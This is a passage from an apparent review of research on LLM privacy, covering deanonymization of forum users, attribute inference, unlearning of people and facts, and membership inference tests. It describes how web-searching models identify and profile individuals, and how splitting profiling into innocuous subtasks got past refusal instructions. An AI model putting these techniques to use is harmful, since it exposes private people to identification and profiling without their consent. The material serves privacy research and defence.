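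### Finding the person behind an account

Several traits together can identify someone. If "trailmouse" mentions payroll deadlines, a small mill town and a brother who was in the newspaper, few people other than Ana fit the description.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could identify people from their posts. Their subjects were 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to a model that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

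In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When they accepted only the most confident matches, so that 99% were correct, they found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, which compares lists of features such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Their method also identified far fewer people when it had less information about them. The researchers split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users into those from a general film forum and those from more specialized ones, then tried to match each user's two sets of comments using only what they had said about particular films. With 90% of the matches correct, they identified 8.5% of the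 users. The figure was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

In all these tests, every person had a match to find. Most people whom a real searcher looks up may have no second account, and each of them is a chance to accuse the wrong person. Let $\pi$ be the share of people who do have a match. Let $T$ be the share of those whom the method matches correctly, $M$ the share whom it matches to the wrong account, and $F$ the share of people without a match for whom it names one anyway. The share of its matches that are correct is then

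$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi M + (1 - \pi)F}$$

Lermen and colleagues report that their method could still find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, that requires $F$ to be at most about one in a million. But the experiment included only 5,000 people without a match, so the result can only mean that the method made no false matches among them at that level of confidence. That is also consistent with a true false-match rate of 6 in 10,000, at which fewer than 2% of the matches would be correct. The method works well when a searcher has good reason to think that Ana has an account on the forum, but there is much less evidence that it works when most of the people being searched for have no account there.

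The researchers also tested the model on people whose identities they didn't know. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 had described their past research. The model named 11 of these scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they couldn't be certain. Tools that anonymize text might offer some protection, but according to *AgentDoxx* (2026), earlier evaluations tested them only against models that couldn't search the web.

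### Text that other people wrote

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what people wrote or said themselves. Ana can delete her own posts, so she needs to know what a model can infer from Luka's blog or her employer's website. Researchers have rarely measured this. *Position* (2025) describes inference about bystanders as a different threat from leaking memorized data, and notes that much of the small literature on such inference concerns older techniques.

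Court decisions are one example of text that describes people but is written by someone else. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023) tested whether models could name the people in anonymized Swiss judgments. The best models could identify people from Wikipedia articles with the names removed, but struggled with the judgments. The subjects of Wikipedia articles are mostly well known, and the models had probably read the articles in training, so they may have identified people from memory. Models have improved a great deal since 2023. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) tested re-identification on Wikipedia, rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and invented clinical notes.

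The study closest to Ana's situation is *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a system that starts with a person's name, searches the web, and uses each new fact to plan the next search. It found an average of 68 facts about each of 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations, who confirmed 92% of the facts as correct. Three-quarters of the volunteers found information that somebody had published without their consent.

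In one case, the system inferred where a volunteer's family home was and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was from the times and places of posts about cafés and restaurants, none of which stated either fact. Those posts were the volunteer's own, but in an earlier test on 30 computer scientists, many of the facts came from university and academic websites, which the researchers took as a sign that people don't control much of what is public about them. The study doesn't separate what the system inferred from other people's pages from what it read there, so it shows more clearly how much a search can collect about someone than how much it can deduce. It also doesn't compare the results with base rates. A guess that a computer scientist uses GitHub, a site for sharing code, would often be right, while a guess that they won a particular award almost never would be.

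*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests only what a model can infer about a person from text written by somebody else, in this case an AI assistant. The experiment gave assistants the stored records of invented users, including records that pointed to a condition such as diabetes. The assistants then answered routine messages for the users, such as messages about hotel bookings or company dinners. A second model read only the message and the reply, and guessed what sensitive trait the user might have. An assistant might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies without ever mentioning diabetes.

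The researchers repeated the test without the sensitive records and subtracted the result:

$$\text{Leakage} = \Pr[\text{correct guess} \mid \text{records}] - \Pr[\text{correct guess} \mid \text{no records}]$$

The second term is the base rate, which includes lucky guesses and anything that the user's ordinary habits suggest. The assistants had instructions to protect the user's privacy, and recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google named the condition in fewer than 1% of cases, but the leakage was 25.2% for OpenAI's model and about 16% for the other two. These figures count a case as a leak if the condition could be guessed within three tries from any of five replies, so a single reply would reveal it less often. Even so, they show that a model can reveal a condition without naming it.

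Luka might do the same, probably without noticing, if he wrote about a holiday with Ana and described her choice of room. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts that each revealed one trait of an invented author. The participants did only a little better than chance at recognizing which traits a model could infer. When they were told the trait and tried to rewrite the text to hide it, they succeeded 28% of the time.

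### Why unlearning does not reach this ability

GPT-4 can place the commuter in Melbourne by combining the comment in its prompt with general information about where drivers make hook turns, without any stored information about the commuter. Staab and colleagues checked whether memorization could explain their results by giving most of the models the beginnings of 720 long Reddit comments to continue. The few continuations that closely matched the original comments were things like well-known jokes and web addresses.

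Chen and colleagues' test on computer scientists supports this. Without web search, GPT-4o produced about four supposed facts per person, and none were correct. With search, it produced nearly eight, and 71% were correct. Almost all the correct facts came from the web rather than the model's weights.

So even a model that met the retraining standard would make the same inferences about Ana if someone pasted Luka's blog into the prompt. Preventing these inferences, like preventing the guess about her asthma, would mean removing general knowledge that the model needs. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that weakening a model's reasoning makes it less useful.

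They propose instead that people change their text before posting it. Their method rewrites the most revealing words and adds a string of characters that causes a model to refuse when someone asks about the author. On models with public weights, it reduced the accuracy of attribute inference from around 50% to below 5%. This could help Ana with her next forum post, but not with Luka's blog, which only Luka can edit, or with copies that somebody has already made.

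A developer could instead tell its model to refuse such requests. Chen and colleagues added such an instruction to four models, and it blocked almost nothing. Their system splits profiling into small tasks, such as scoring a search result or extracting details from a page, and each task looks like ordinary office work.

### Facts assembled during training

A model may also make the inference during training, so that nobody has to supply Luka's blog when asking about Ana. *Connecting the Dots* tested this with five tasks, including the one in which GPT-3.5 identified a hidden city as Paris. An uninformed guess would rarely be right, although Paris is a likelier guess than most. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. In some cases, a model could learn the hidden fact by training on examples but not by reading them in a prompt. A developer that tests what documents reveal by pasting them into a prompt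 could therefore miss something the model would learn from training on them.

Models have also made other connections between things they learned separately. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested the reverse, whether a model could identify a chatbot from its answers. GPT-4o first learned the names and habits of invented chatbots from descriptions, then saw examples of one chatbot's answers without its name. It could identify at least one of the chatbots this way, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. A model that had learned about Ana from Luka's blog might likewise recognize her in an anonymous post.

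A model might also draw the wrong conclusion. Huang, Zhu and colleagues studied five models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) and concluded that the same mechanism produces both correct and false deductions. The models learned to associate two things from few examples, whether or not the two were related. If several people from Ana's town had worked at the mill, a model might report that Ana had too.

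None of these experiments involved a real person whom relatives had described in scattered documents. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews later research, but much of it concerns how training changes a model's own behaviour, such as whether a model that has learned to write insecure code can report that it does so. The experiments also taught the relevant facts through fine-tuning, where those facts make up a far larger share of the data than a blog and a newspaper profile would in ordinary training. The results make it plausible that a model could learn Ana's home town from training data that never states it, but they don't show how often this happens to private people.

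## Whether the routes back to a fact can be cut at an acceptable cost

A developer that wants its model to forget Ana's home town has to remove that fact and break every route by which the model could infer it. All the routes in EDU-RELAT are known, because researchers invented its families and wrote its rules. Nobody has a complete list of routes for a model trained on the web. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang and colleagues therefore propose looking for the routes by questioning the model itself.

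### Finding the cheapest cut

The method starts from a target fact, such as "Ron Weasley is Ginny Weasley's brother", and searches outwards from Ron. It prompts the model for facts about him, lists the people and things in the answer, and prompts the model for how each is connected to him. It repeats this for each one, up to a fixed number of steps, and records every chain that reaches Ginny, such as the one through their father, Arthur.

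The model's answers may leave out a connection that it could still use. The method therefore also uses a tool that translates numbers from the model's intermediate layers into words the model represented but did not write. On one of the two models tested, this raised the number of usable chains from 828 to 1,376.

A chain that connects two people doesn't always imply the target fact. Ron and Draco Malfoy both go to Hogwarts, for example, but they aren't brothers. The method therefore uses a language model to check whether the facts in each chain support the target, and discards the chains that don't. It also uses multiple-choice questions to check that the model being edited identifies each fact correctly and with high confidence.

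The last step is to choose what to remove. Breaking a chain takes the removal of only one of its facts, and a fact that belongs to several chains breaks them all. Write $c(t)$ for the model's confidence in a fact $t$, and $P_1, P_2, \dots$ for the chains. The method removes the target together with the set

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t) \quad \text{such that } C \text{ contains a fact from every } P_i$$

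This is called a minimum cut. The method weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, so it tends to remove low-confidence facts.

Suppose a model can infer Ana's home town in two ways. It is 90% confident that Luka is her brother and 60% confident that he grew up in the town. It is also 70% confident that she went to a certain school and 80% confident that the school is in the town. The method blocks both routes by removing the facts with the lowest total confidence, which are where Luka grew up and where Ana went to school (0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3). Removing the fact that Luka is Ana's brother, instead of where he grew up, would raise the total to 1.6. The method would therefore delete a fact about Luka alone and keep one about Ana, who made the request. A developer could fix this by giving more weight to facts about people who didn't request deletion, but Wang and colleagues weight facts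 by confidence only.

### What the cut saves

Wang and colleagues tested the method on facts from the Harry Potter books, using Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 31 billion. Both are much larger than the models in the EDU-RELAT experiment. For each model, they targeted the 100 facts with the most supporting chains. They then compared removing the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact the search had found, and the targets plus the minimum cut. The table gives the results for negative preference optimization with a penalty for damage to the retain set.

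| Model | Removed | Number of facts | Chains broken or weakened | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 | All supporting facts too | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 4 | Minimum cut too | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen 3.5 | All supporting facts too | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Minimum cut too | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

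The minimum cut worked well on Qwen. It broke nearly as many chains as removing every supporting fact, and it changed only 11% of the model's answers about nearby facts instead of 39%. The developer would face a harder choice on Gemma. Removing every supporting fact broke almost all the chains but changed four-fifths of the nearby answers, while the minimum cut left most of those answers unchanged but also left many chains usable. One reason may be that the search found fewer chains on Gemma. It kept 1,376, whereas the researchers' reference list, compiled from the books, contained 2,794 that Gemma could use.

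The retain penalty also mattered. When the researchers removed all the supporting facts from Gemma without this penalty, the model forgot the Weasleys and got a perfect chains score of 1.000, but only because it had stopped working. No nearby answer stayed the same, and the model scored zero on a test of general reasoning.

A target can still be deduced when its chains score is high. A chain scores 1 if the model now gets any fact in it wrong, and otherwise scores the fraction by which the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact has fallen. The researchers averaged these scores over all the chains for a target. If ten chains lead to a fact and the method breaks nine but leaves the tenth untouched, the score is 0.9, yet anyone can still deduce the fact from the remaining chain. Wei and colleagues' test, in which a judge tries to infer the target from what the model still affirms, comes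 closer to what Ana needs to know.

Some of the improvement also came from extra training rather than a good choice of facts. The minimum cut gave Qwen 236 examples to unlearn instead of 100. When the researchers expanded the target-only set to 236 examples, its score rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about half the gain from the minimum cut.

Developers often prefer LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, the same method scored -0.377 on Qwen when it removed only the targets and -0.051 with the minimum cut. A negative score means that, on balance, the model became more confident about the supporting facts. Plain gradient ascent scored much higher, at 0.109 when it removed only the targets and 0.789 with the minimum cut, but it damaged the model's reasoning.

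The minimum cut also worked less well when there were more facts to remove. Averaged over five unlearning methods, its score on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The researchers suspect that the search missed more chains for the additional targets. In EDU-RELAT, removing one person meant removing about 11 facts, so 200 facts would cover about 18 people. A developer with millions of users could receive requests from that many people in a day.

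All of these targets are facts about fictional characters, so the harm from forgetting may be greater than it looks here. Nobody is harmed if a model forgets who Arthur Weasley's children are, but Luka might mind if it forgot where he grew up.

### Why well-connected facts react differently

A minimum cut treats every confidently held fact as equally hard to remove, but a fact's connections to other facts seem to affect what happens to it. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this using Harry Potter and US senators from 2000 to 2010. For the senators, they built a network of 1,550 people and other items, linking those mentioned together in Wikipedia articles. They wrote 300 questions about the senators, took another 300 about Harry Potter from Eldan and Russinovich, and added three persuasive rewordings of each question.

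They gave each question a score for how much of the network it touched:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{n} f(n) \times 0.85^{\,h(n)}$$

Here $f(n)$ is how often the question mentions item $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of steps from that item to the nearest of a few central figures. A question that mentions one leading senator scores 1. If it also mentions a bill two steps away, it scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

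Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters were more likely to answer a question correctly if it had a high score, meaning that the fact it asked about was well connected. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.51. After Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, they fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting on other text, they were negative for every model and both subjects, at -0.14 to -0.25, so the models had become less likely to answer correctly when the fact was well connected.

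Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method does to the model. The Harry Potter method, which trains in bland answers, probably leaves the underlying connections alone, so a fact with many connections can still come back through one of them. But such a fact probably also shares many weights with its neighbours, so gradient ascent damages it each time it is applied to one of them. The researchers inferred this from the models' answers and didn't trace it in the weights.

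They tested this by rewriting questions, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. When they raised the scores of low-scoring questions this way, correct answers rose from 11% to 69% after the Harry Potter method and fell from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. A more specific question is usually easier, which could account for some of the rise, but not for the fall. Still, a correlation of -0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation in which answers survive, so a developer couldn't use it to predict whether any one fact would survive.

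The choice of method made a large difference for the senators, who are real people. The largest model answered 55.5% of the questions about them correctly before unlearning, 50.6% after the Harry Potter method and 29.4% after gradient ascent. However, gradient ascent made the model more likely to invent answers to the best-connected questions.

Shah and colleagues conclude that public figures are harder to remove cleanly than private people, whose facts have few connections. Their results support this only for the Harry Potter method. If their results for gradient ascent also hold for private people, the few scattered facts about Ana would be more likely to survive that method than the facts about a senator.

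### Removing whole people

So far the targets have been single facts or a whole subject such as Harry Potter, but someone who asks to be forgotten usually wants a model to lose everything about her. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of forgetting in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* They used six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and 60 invented people. Each person had about 24 images, including faces, fingerprints and documents, and 25 recorded attributes, such as an address and a date of birth. Many also had stated relationships with others in the set.

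The researchers trained the models on about 10,000 questions and answers about all 60 people. They then tried to remove one or five of the people with seven unlearning methods, and asked kinds of questions that were not in the training. Some questions gave an attribute and asked whose it was. Others asked the model to reconstruct something from relationships, for example to identify a person given one of their friends.

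The next table shows results for one of the more selective methods on Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The method changes only the weights in the language part of the model that matter most for the people it is removing.

| Correct answers | Before learning about the people | After learning | After unlearning five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five forgotten people, direct questions | 10.5% | 98.6% | 44.8% |
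| Five forgotten people, reconstruction | 24.4% | 71.1% | 75.6% |
| Other 55 people, direct questions | 9.5% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Other 55 people, reconstruction | 26.7% | 71.9% | 66.3% |

The rise from 71.1% to 75.6% is only two more correct answers, because there were just 45 reconstruction questions about the five people. The more important result is that reconstruction didn't fall at all, while direct recall fell by more than half. Both figures for the forgotten people also remained far above the first column, which shows how many answers a model could get right without having learned about these people.

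On the version with 8 billion parameters, the same method came much closer to matching the untrained model. Direct recall fell to 14.3% and reconstruction to 33.3%, compared with 28.9% for the untrained model. But removing five people also reduced correct answers to direct questions about the other 55 from 100% to 64.0%.

The trade-off was better on an older model, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. A version of the method that changes the vision part cut reconstruction from 75.6% to 13.3%, and the model still answered 93.9% of the direct questions about the other people. However, the untrained model had scored 62.2% on the reconstruction questions, presumably because many answers were easy to guess. A model never trained on the five people would score far above 13.3%, so the altered model doesn't meet the retraining standard. Anyone who noticed its unusually low score on those five people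 could guess that the developer had removed them.

A method can also block a question in one direction and leave the reverse open. Sun and colleagues tested facts that a model could recall in both directions before unlearning, such as a person's address and whose address it is. After unlearning, Qwen3-VL-4B could still give the attribute from the person's name for 40% of these facts, and could name the person from the attribute for all of them. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 4% and 60%. On LLaVA, the pattern was reversed. A developer that tests only questions that name Ana would not catch a model that still identifies her when asked which payroll clerk has asthma.

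Attributes that many people share were the hardest to remove. Across several models and versions of the method, at least one kind of question recovered a forgotten person's gender every time and nationality 83% of the time, but an ID number only 31% of the time. This is partly because the models still had to retain other people's genders and nationalities, so they could answer correctly by giving a likely value.

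Results for removing one person also did not reliably predict results for removing five. After the method removed one person from Qwen3-VL-4B, the model answered only 23.8% of direct questions about that person and one of nine reconstruction questions. But it also answered only 68.6% of direct questions about the other 59 people, a much larger loss than when the method removed five. On most models, removing five people instead of one left more traces of the forgotten people.

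### Questions that leave out the name

Reconstruction questions about real people can be harder to block, because a model may have read about those people in thousands of places. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tested this with questions that describe someone without naming them. A question might mention the person who proposed the Hyperloop, a high-speed transport system, and ask which of several other facts applies to the same person. The right answer would be the one about Neuralink, because Elon Musk is behind both. The wrong answers describe people of the same gender and roughly the same generation, so that a model can't rule them out by date or pronoun.

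Maharjan and Liu tried to remove Musk from two models with 8 billion parameters, using 300 questions and answers about him. They tested the models only on questions that didn't name him and that the models had answered correctly before unlearning. After unlearning with each of three methods, Qwen 3 still answered 58% to 69% of them correctly. In about nine out of ten cases, it wrote Musk's name in its reasoning before answering. Negative preference optimization had greatly reduced its ability to answer direct questions about him, but plain gradient ascent had barely reduced it, so some of these failures were also failures of ordinary unlearning.

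On Llama 3, accuracy fell to between 35% and 40%, and the model almost never named Musk with two of the methods. But it also lost about half or more of its correct answers about other people, so the researchers attribute the result to general damage.

The same pattern appeared with other celebrities, whom the unlearned model named in more than 74% of cases. For less famous people, it never wrote the name but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions correctly. Maharjan and Liu think it had learned to connect the facts directly, without using the name. A filter that checks for Ana's name would not catch such answers. However, the less famous people in the study all had Wikipedia articles of at least 15 sentences.

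Hiding a person's name makes them harder to find. Even without any unlearning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 78% of questions about lesser-known actors when given their names and 62% when given only a description. Blocking Ana's name would therefore stop people who search by name and give her some protection against those who know only a detail or two about her.

### Methods that aim at the person

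Some newer methods try to remove a person rather than a list of answers. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. They run many prompts about the target person and many about other people, and compare the averages:

$$d = \text{mean}(\text{activations for the target}) - \text{mean}(\text{activations for others})$$

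The result is a direction in the model's activations typical of prompts about that person. When the activations point strongly in this direction, a small added component shrinks the part that lies along it and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers then train the model to behave this way without the added component.

They tested the method on famous people, with indirect questions that used nicknames, descriptions, other languages or hints about relationships. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the share of questions that recovered something about the target fell from 63.9% to 20.2%. For hints about relationships, the kind of question closest to Ana's case, it fell from 79.0% to 15.5%. With four other methods, between 54% and 75% of all the questions still recovered something, although nobody had tuned those methods against such attacks.

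The method also did very well on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. After it removed 20 of them, a statistical test could hardly distinguish the model from one that had never been trained on them, and the model's general performance matched the original's. But this was a single run on an easy version of Ana's problem.

The method didn't work on every model. On Llama with 3 billion parameters and on two reasoning models with 8 billion, the target's name rarely or never appeared in the answers, but the models gave words associated with the target 3 to 11 times as much probability as before. Larger reasoning models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, didn't have this problem. The main side effect was that the method could also suppress similar musicians whom nobody had asked it to remove. General knowledge mostly survived, with losses of about 4 percentage points on two of eight benchmarks.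 Mahmood and colleagues don't claim that the information is permanently gone.

Their method requires someone to write a varied set of prompts about the target. *From Anchors to Supervision*, which prompts the model to list what it associates with a person, needs only a name or a short description. It reports that, for eight famous people, negative preference optimization with these lists cut the model's score on questions about the target from 0.678 to 0.330. The score for people and things close to the target also fell, from 0.690 to 0.404, and a general trivia score fell from 0.41 to 0.17. Gradient ascent lowered the score for these neighbours only slightly, to 0.638, but the model also retained most of its knowledge of the target, scoring 0.537.

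The researchers also varied the share of true statements in the generated lists from none to all, and the results hardly changed. That is convenient for a developer, who may be unable to check what the model has written about Ana. But it also suggests that the method weakens whatever the model connects with the name, rather than particular facts, which would help explain the damage to neighbours.

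### Private people

The real people in these experiments are senators, entertainers, athletes and technology executives, and the closest substitutes for private people are invented ones. Private people differ from both groups in ways that could make forgetting easier or harder.

Some of the most sensitive private facts have no routes to cut. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can infer one person's social insurance number from another's, or from a birthday, so a developer only has to remove the number itself. Even then, removal can fail, since the researchers could still recover supposedly forgotten information from the probabilities that the unlearned models gave to possible next words.

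There are routes back to Ana's home town, but probably only a few. In a larger run on Qwen with 200 Harry Potter facts, Wang and colleagues found an average of about 20 usable chains per fact. If only two or three chains lead to her home town, a minimum cut would remove very little, and perhaps nothing about Luka if the developer chooses sensible weights for the cut.

Finding those routes may be the harder part. The search depends on the model's answers about the target, and a model whose training data includes only one blog about Ana may invent relatives for her. It may also have learned the true facts too weakly for them to pass the confidence check. The method would then leave those facts in place, and a user who supplied the right hint might still bring them out. The developer also couldn't tell how many routes the search had missed, because there are no novels about Ana from which to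 compile a reference list.

The damage would also fall on different people. When removing one singer damages a model's information about another, the model may keep most of that information because thousands of other texts still describe the second singer. Luka may appear in only a handful of texts, several of which also mention Ana. The experiments average the damage over many neighbouring facts, which could hide the loss of nearly everything about one brother.

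Researchers could test this with volunteers, much as Staufer and Morehouse asked EU residents to check what GPT-4o associated with their names. The volunteers and their relatives would have to agree on which facts to remove and which to keep, and the researchers would need a model whose weights they could change. They could ask the model about the volunteers and their relatives before and after removing the facts.

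## Whether anyone can verify that a person has been forgotten

Suppose the developer tells Ana that its model has forgotten her. She can ask the model about herself, but the result is hard to interpret. If the model refuses to answer, the developer may only have suppressed information the model still holds. If it answers correctly, it may have learned the fact from Luka's blog. Ana needs something like a membership test to find out whether her own posts still affect the model.

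### How a membership test works

A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts the words. For a text $x$ of $n$ words, it is

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Training on a text lowers the loss on it. But the loss is also low on any text that is easy to predict, such as "good morning everyone", so a tester needs a comparison. In the strongest tests, the tester trains many reference models, some with Ana's post and some without it, and records the loss of each. The tester then computes how much better the target model's loss fits one group than the other:

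$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr[\text{loss} \mid \text{trained with the post}]}{\Pr[\text{loss} \mid \text{trained without it}]}$$

Suppose the losses average 2.9 with the post and 3.0 without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.88, $\Lambda$ is about 2. The developer probably used the post, but this is weak evidence for an accusation.

The tester also has to decide how high $\Lambda$ must be before they flag a text. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. A common summary is the AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data, which is 0.5 for guessing. A test can have a good AUC and still rarely identify a text with confidence, so researchers also report the true-positive rate at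 a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Results on language models

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. The tests took fairly little compute, and the models had up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. The AUC stayed below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, for every kind of text except computer code. One reason is that developers train on an enormous amount of text and show the model most of it only about once, so each text leaves little trace. Another is that texts overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared in it.

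Some earlier studies reported better results, but they compared training texts with texts written later. When Duan and colleagues did the same with Wikipedia articles, the best AUC for the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, because the test was then partly detecting how recent an article was.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked whether earlier results were weak because the tests used little compute. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each attack. With ordinary training, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It reached 0.797 for one model after they trained it on the same data ten times.

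Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the most precise measurement so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and inserted their own documents. They had matched these documents in pairs and chose which one of each pair to insert by coin toss. They compared the resulting model with the official one, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

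A single insertion left a measurable trace. In 85% of the pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner, and the AUC was 0.767. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If one in 500 tested documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged would be false alarms.

Forum posts were easier to detect. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, they detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and 16.5% of all documents. But no outsider would have such a close reference model. When the reference was an earlier version of OLMo 2, which anyone can download, the overall figure fell to 2.8%. Repetition also made detection easier, and the test detected 79% of scientific papers that the researchers had inserted eight times.

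### Testing for all of a person's posts

A tester can combine evidence from many texts. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that a developer had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With the downloadable reference, the test would need 87 pairs. Ana has 212 posts, so she might have enough. But she would also need to pair each post with a similar one that the developer had certainly not used, and she would need access to the probabilities the model gives to individual words.

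She might not even need the posts that the developer used. Liu, Zou and Zhu (2026), in *Source-balanced Capped Fisher*, test whether somebody's data was part of a round of fine-tuning by looking only at other documents by the same person. A model that has trained on some of Ana's posts may predict her other posts better because it has picked up her topics and habits. For each new document, they measure how much the fine-tuning raised its probability and how rarely documents from known non-participants gained as much. They average this evidence over up to 16 documents, with a cap so that one strange document can't decide the result. Finally, they compare Ana's score with those of $L$ other non-participants:

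$$p = \frac{1 + k}{L + 1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of non-participants who score at least as high as she does. With 59 non-participants, $p$ is 0.05 or less only if $k$ is at most 2. On a forum, the non-participants could be people who opened their accounts after the fine-tuning.

At a false-positive rate of about 5%, the test missed most participants, detecting 9% of Reddit users, 14% of news sites, 11% of employees in the Enron email collection and 9% of software developers. Allowing 20% false positives raised these figures to between 33% and 70%. These results come from fine-tuning a very small model, with 125 million parameters. Fine-tuning tends to leave clearer traces than the main stage of training. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports an average AUC of 0.826 for single texts. Ana's posts would be a far smaller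 part of the data in the main stage, so she could conclude very little from a negative result.

### How other people's data misleads the test

A test for whether a text was in a model's training data can give a false positive because the model was trained on someone else's near-identical text. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 200 news articles that had near-copies, such as agency reports printed in several newspapers. They fine-tuned models on a near-copy but not on the article itself, then ran the test on the article. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the test flagged 99.7% of these absent articles. For articles without near-copies, false positives stayed at about 1%.

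Suppose a member of Ana's forum replied to one of her posts and quoted nearly all of it. The developer removes Ana's post, retrains the model and keeps the reply. A membership test would probably still report that the developer had trained on her post. The tester could correct for this by including the reply when training every reference model, but would have to know that the reply existed. Liu, Liu and colleagues used such a correction in an experiment with Wikipedia passages and detected the exact passage almost perfectly.

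Training on text that resembles a person's own can also distort the test's results. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers, and papers they had left out became more probable too. The left-out papers gained an average of 0.042 in log-probability per token, and an inserted paper gained only 0.023 more than its left-out partner. The shift was much smaller for StackExchange posts, at 0.007. Training on posts by others in Ana's running club could therefore make her posts look like training data even if the developer had never used hers.

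A negative result can be just as misleading, because a model can learn a fact about Ana from words other than those tested. Luka describes the divorce in his own words, so a test on Ana's text may miss everything he wrote. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on paraphrases instead of near-copies, the test flagged only 10% of the absent articles, with a threshold set for 5%. Duan and colleagues found that changing one word in a training text could make a test classify it as new, although nearly all its information remained.

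A membership score also doesn't show whether a model will reveal what it learned. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. But extracting even the easiest of these would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Other texts do leak. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) prompted a 6.9-billion-parameter model with text from 500 training documents that each contained a real identifier, such as an email address. The model reproduced the identifier for 83 of them, but not when prompted with text from a different document. An average score over thousands of texts would hide such leaks.

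### Three models and three verdicts

To find out what a model can reveal about Ana, a tester has to question it about her and compare its answers with a suitable reference model's. In an invented example, the tester asks 100 questions. The original model answers 80 correctly, a model retrained without her records answers 45, and an unlearned model answers 47.

On the narrow view, the target is 45%, because those answers come from other people's data or from guesses. The unlearned model's score is so close that the difference could be chance. However, models with similar scores can get different questions right, so the tester has to compare them question by question. Suppose the original model also correctly answered every question that the retrained model does, so 35 of its 80 correct answers depended on Ana's records. The unlearned model could score 47% while still revealing 10 of those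 35 answers and losing eight of the other 45, which it could have kept.

On the more demanding view, both the retrained and the unlearned model have failed, because anyone can still learn a lot about Ana from either. How badly they have failed depends on how many of their correct answers are guesses. If a model trained without any text about her, by anyone, would answer 30 of the 100 questions correctly, the unlearned model answers 17 more correctly than guessing would explain. Someone might also be able to use the unlearned model to deduce things about her that none of the questions cover.

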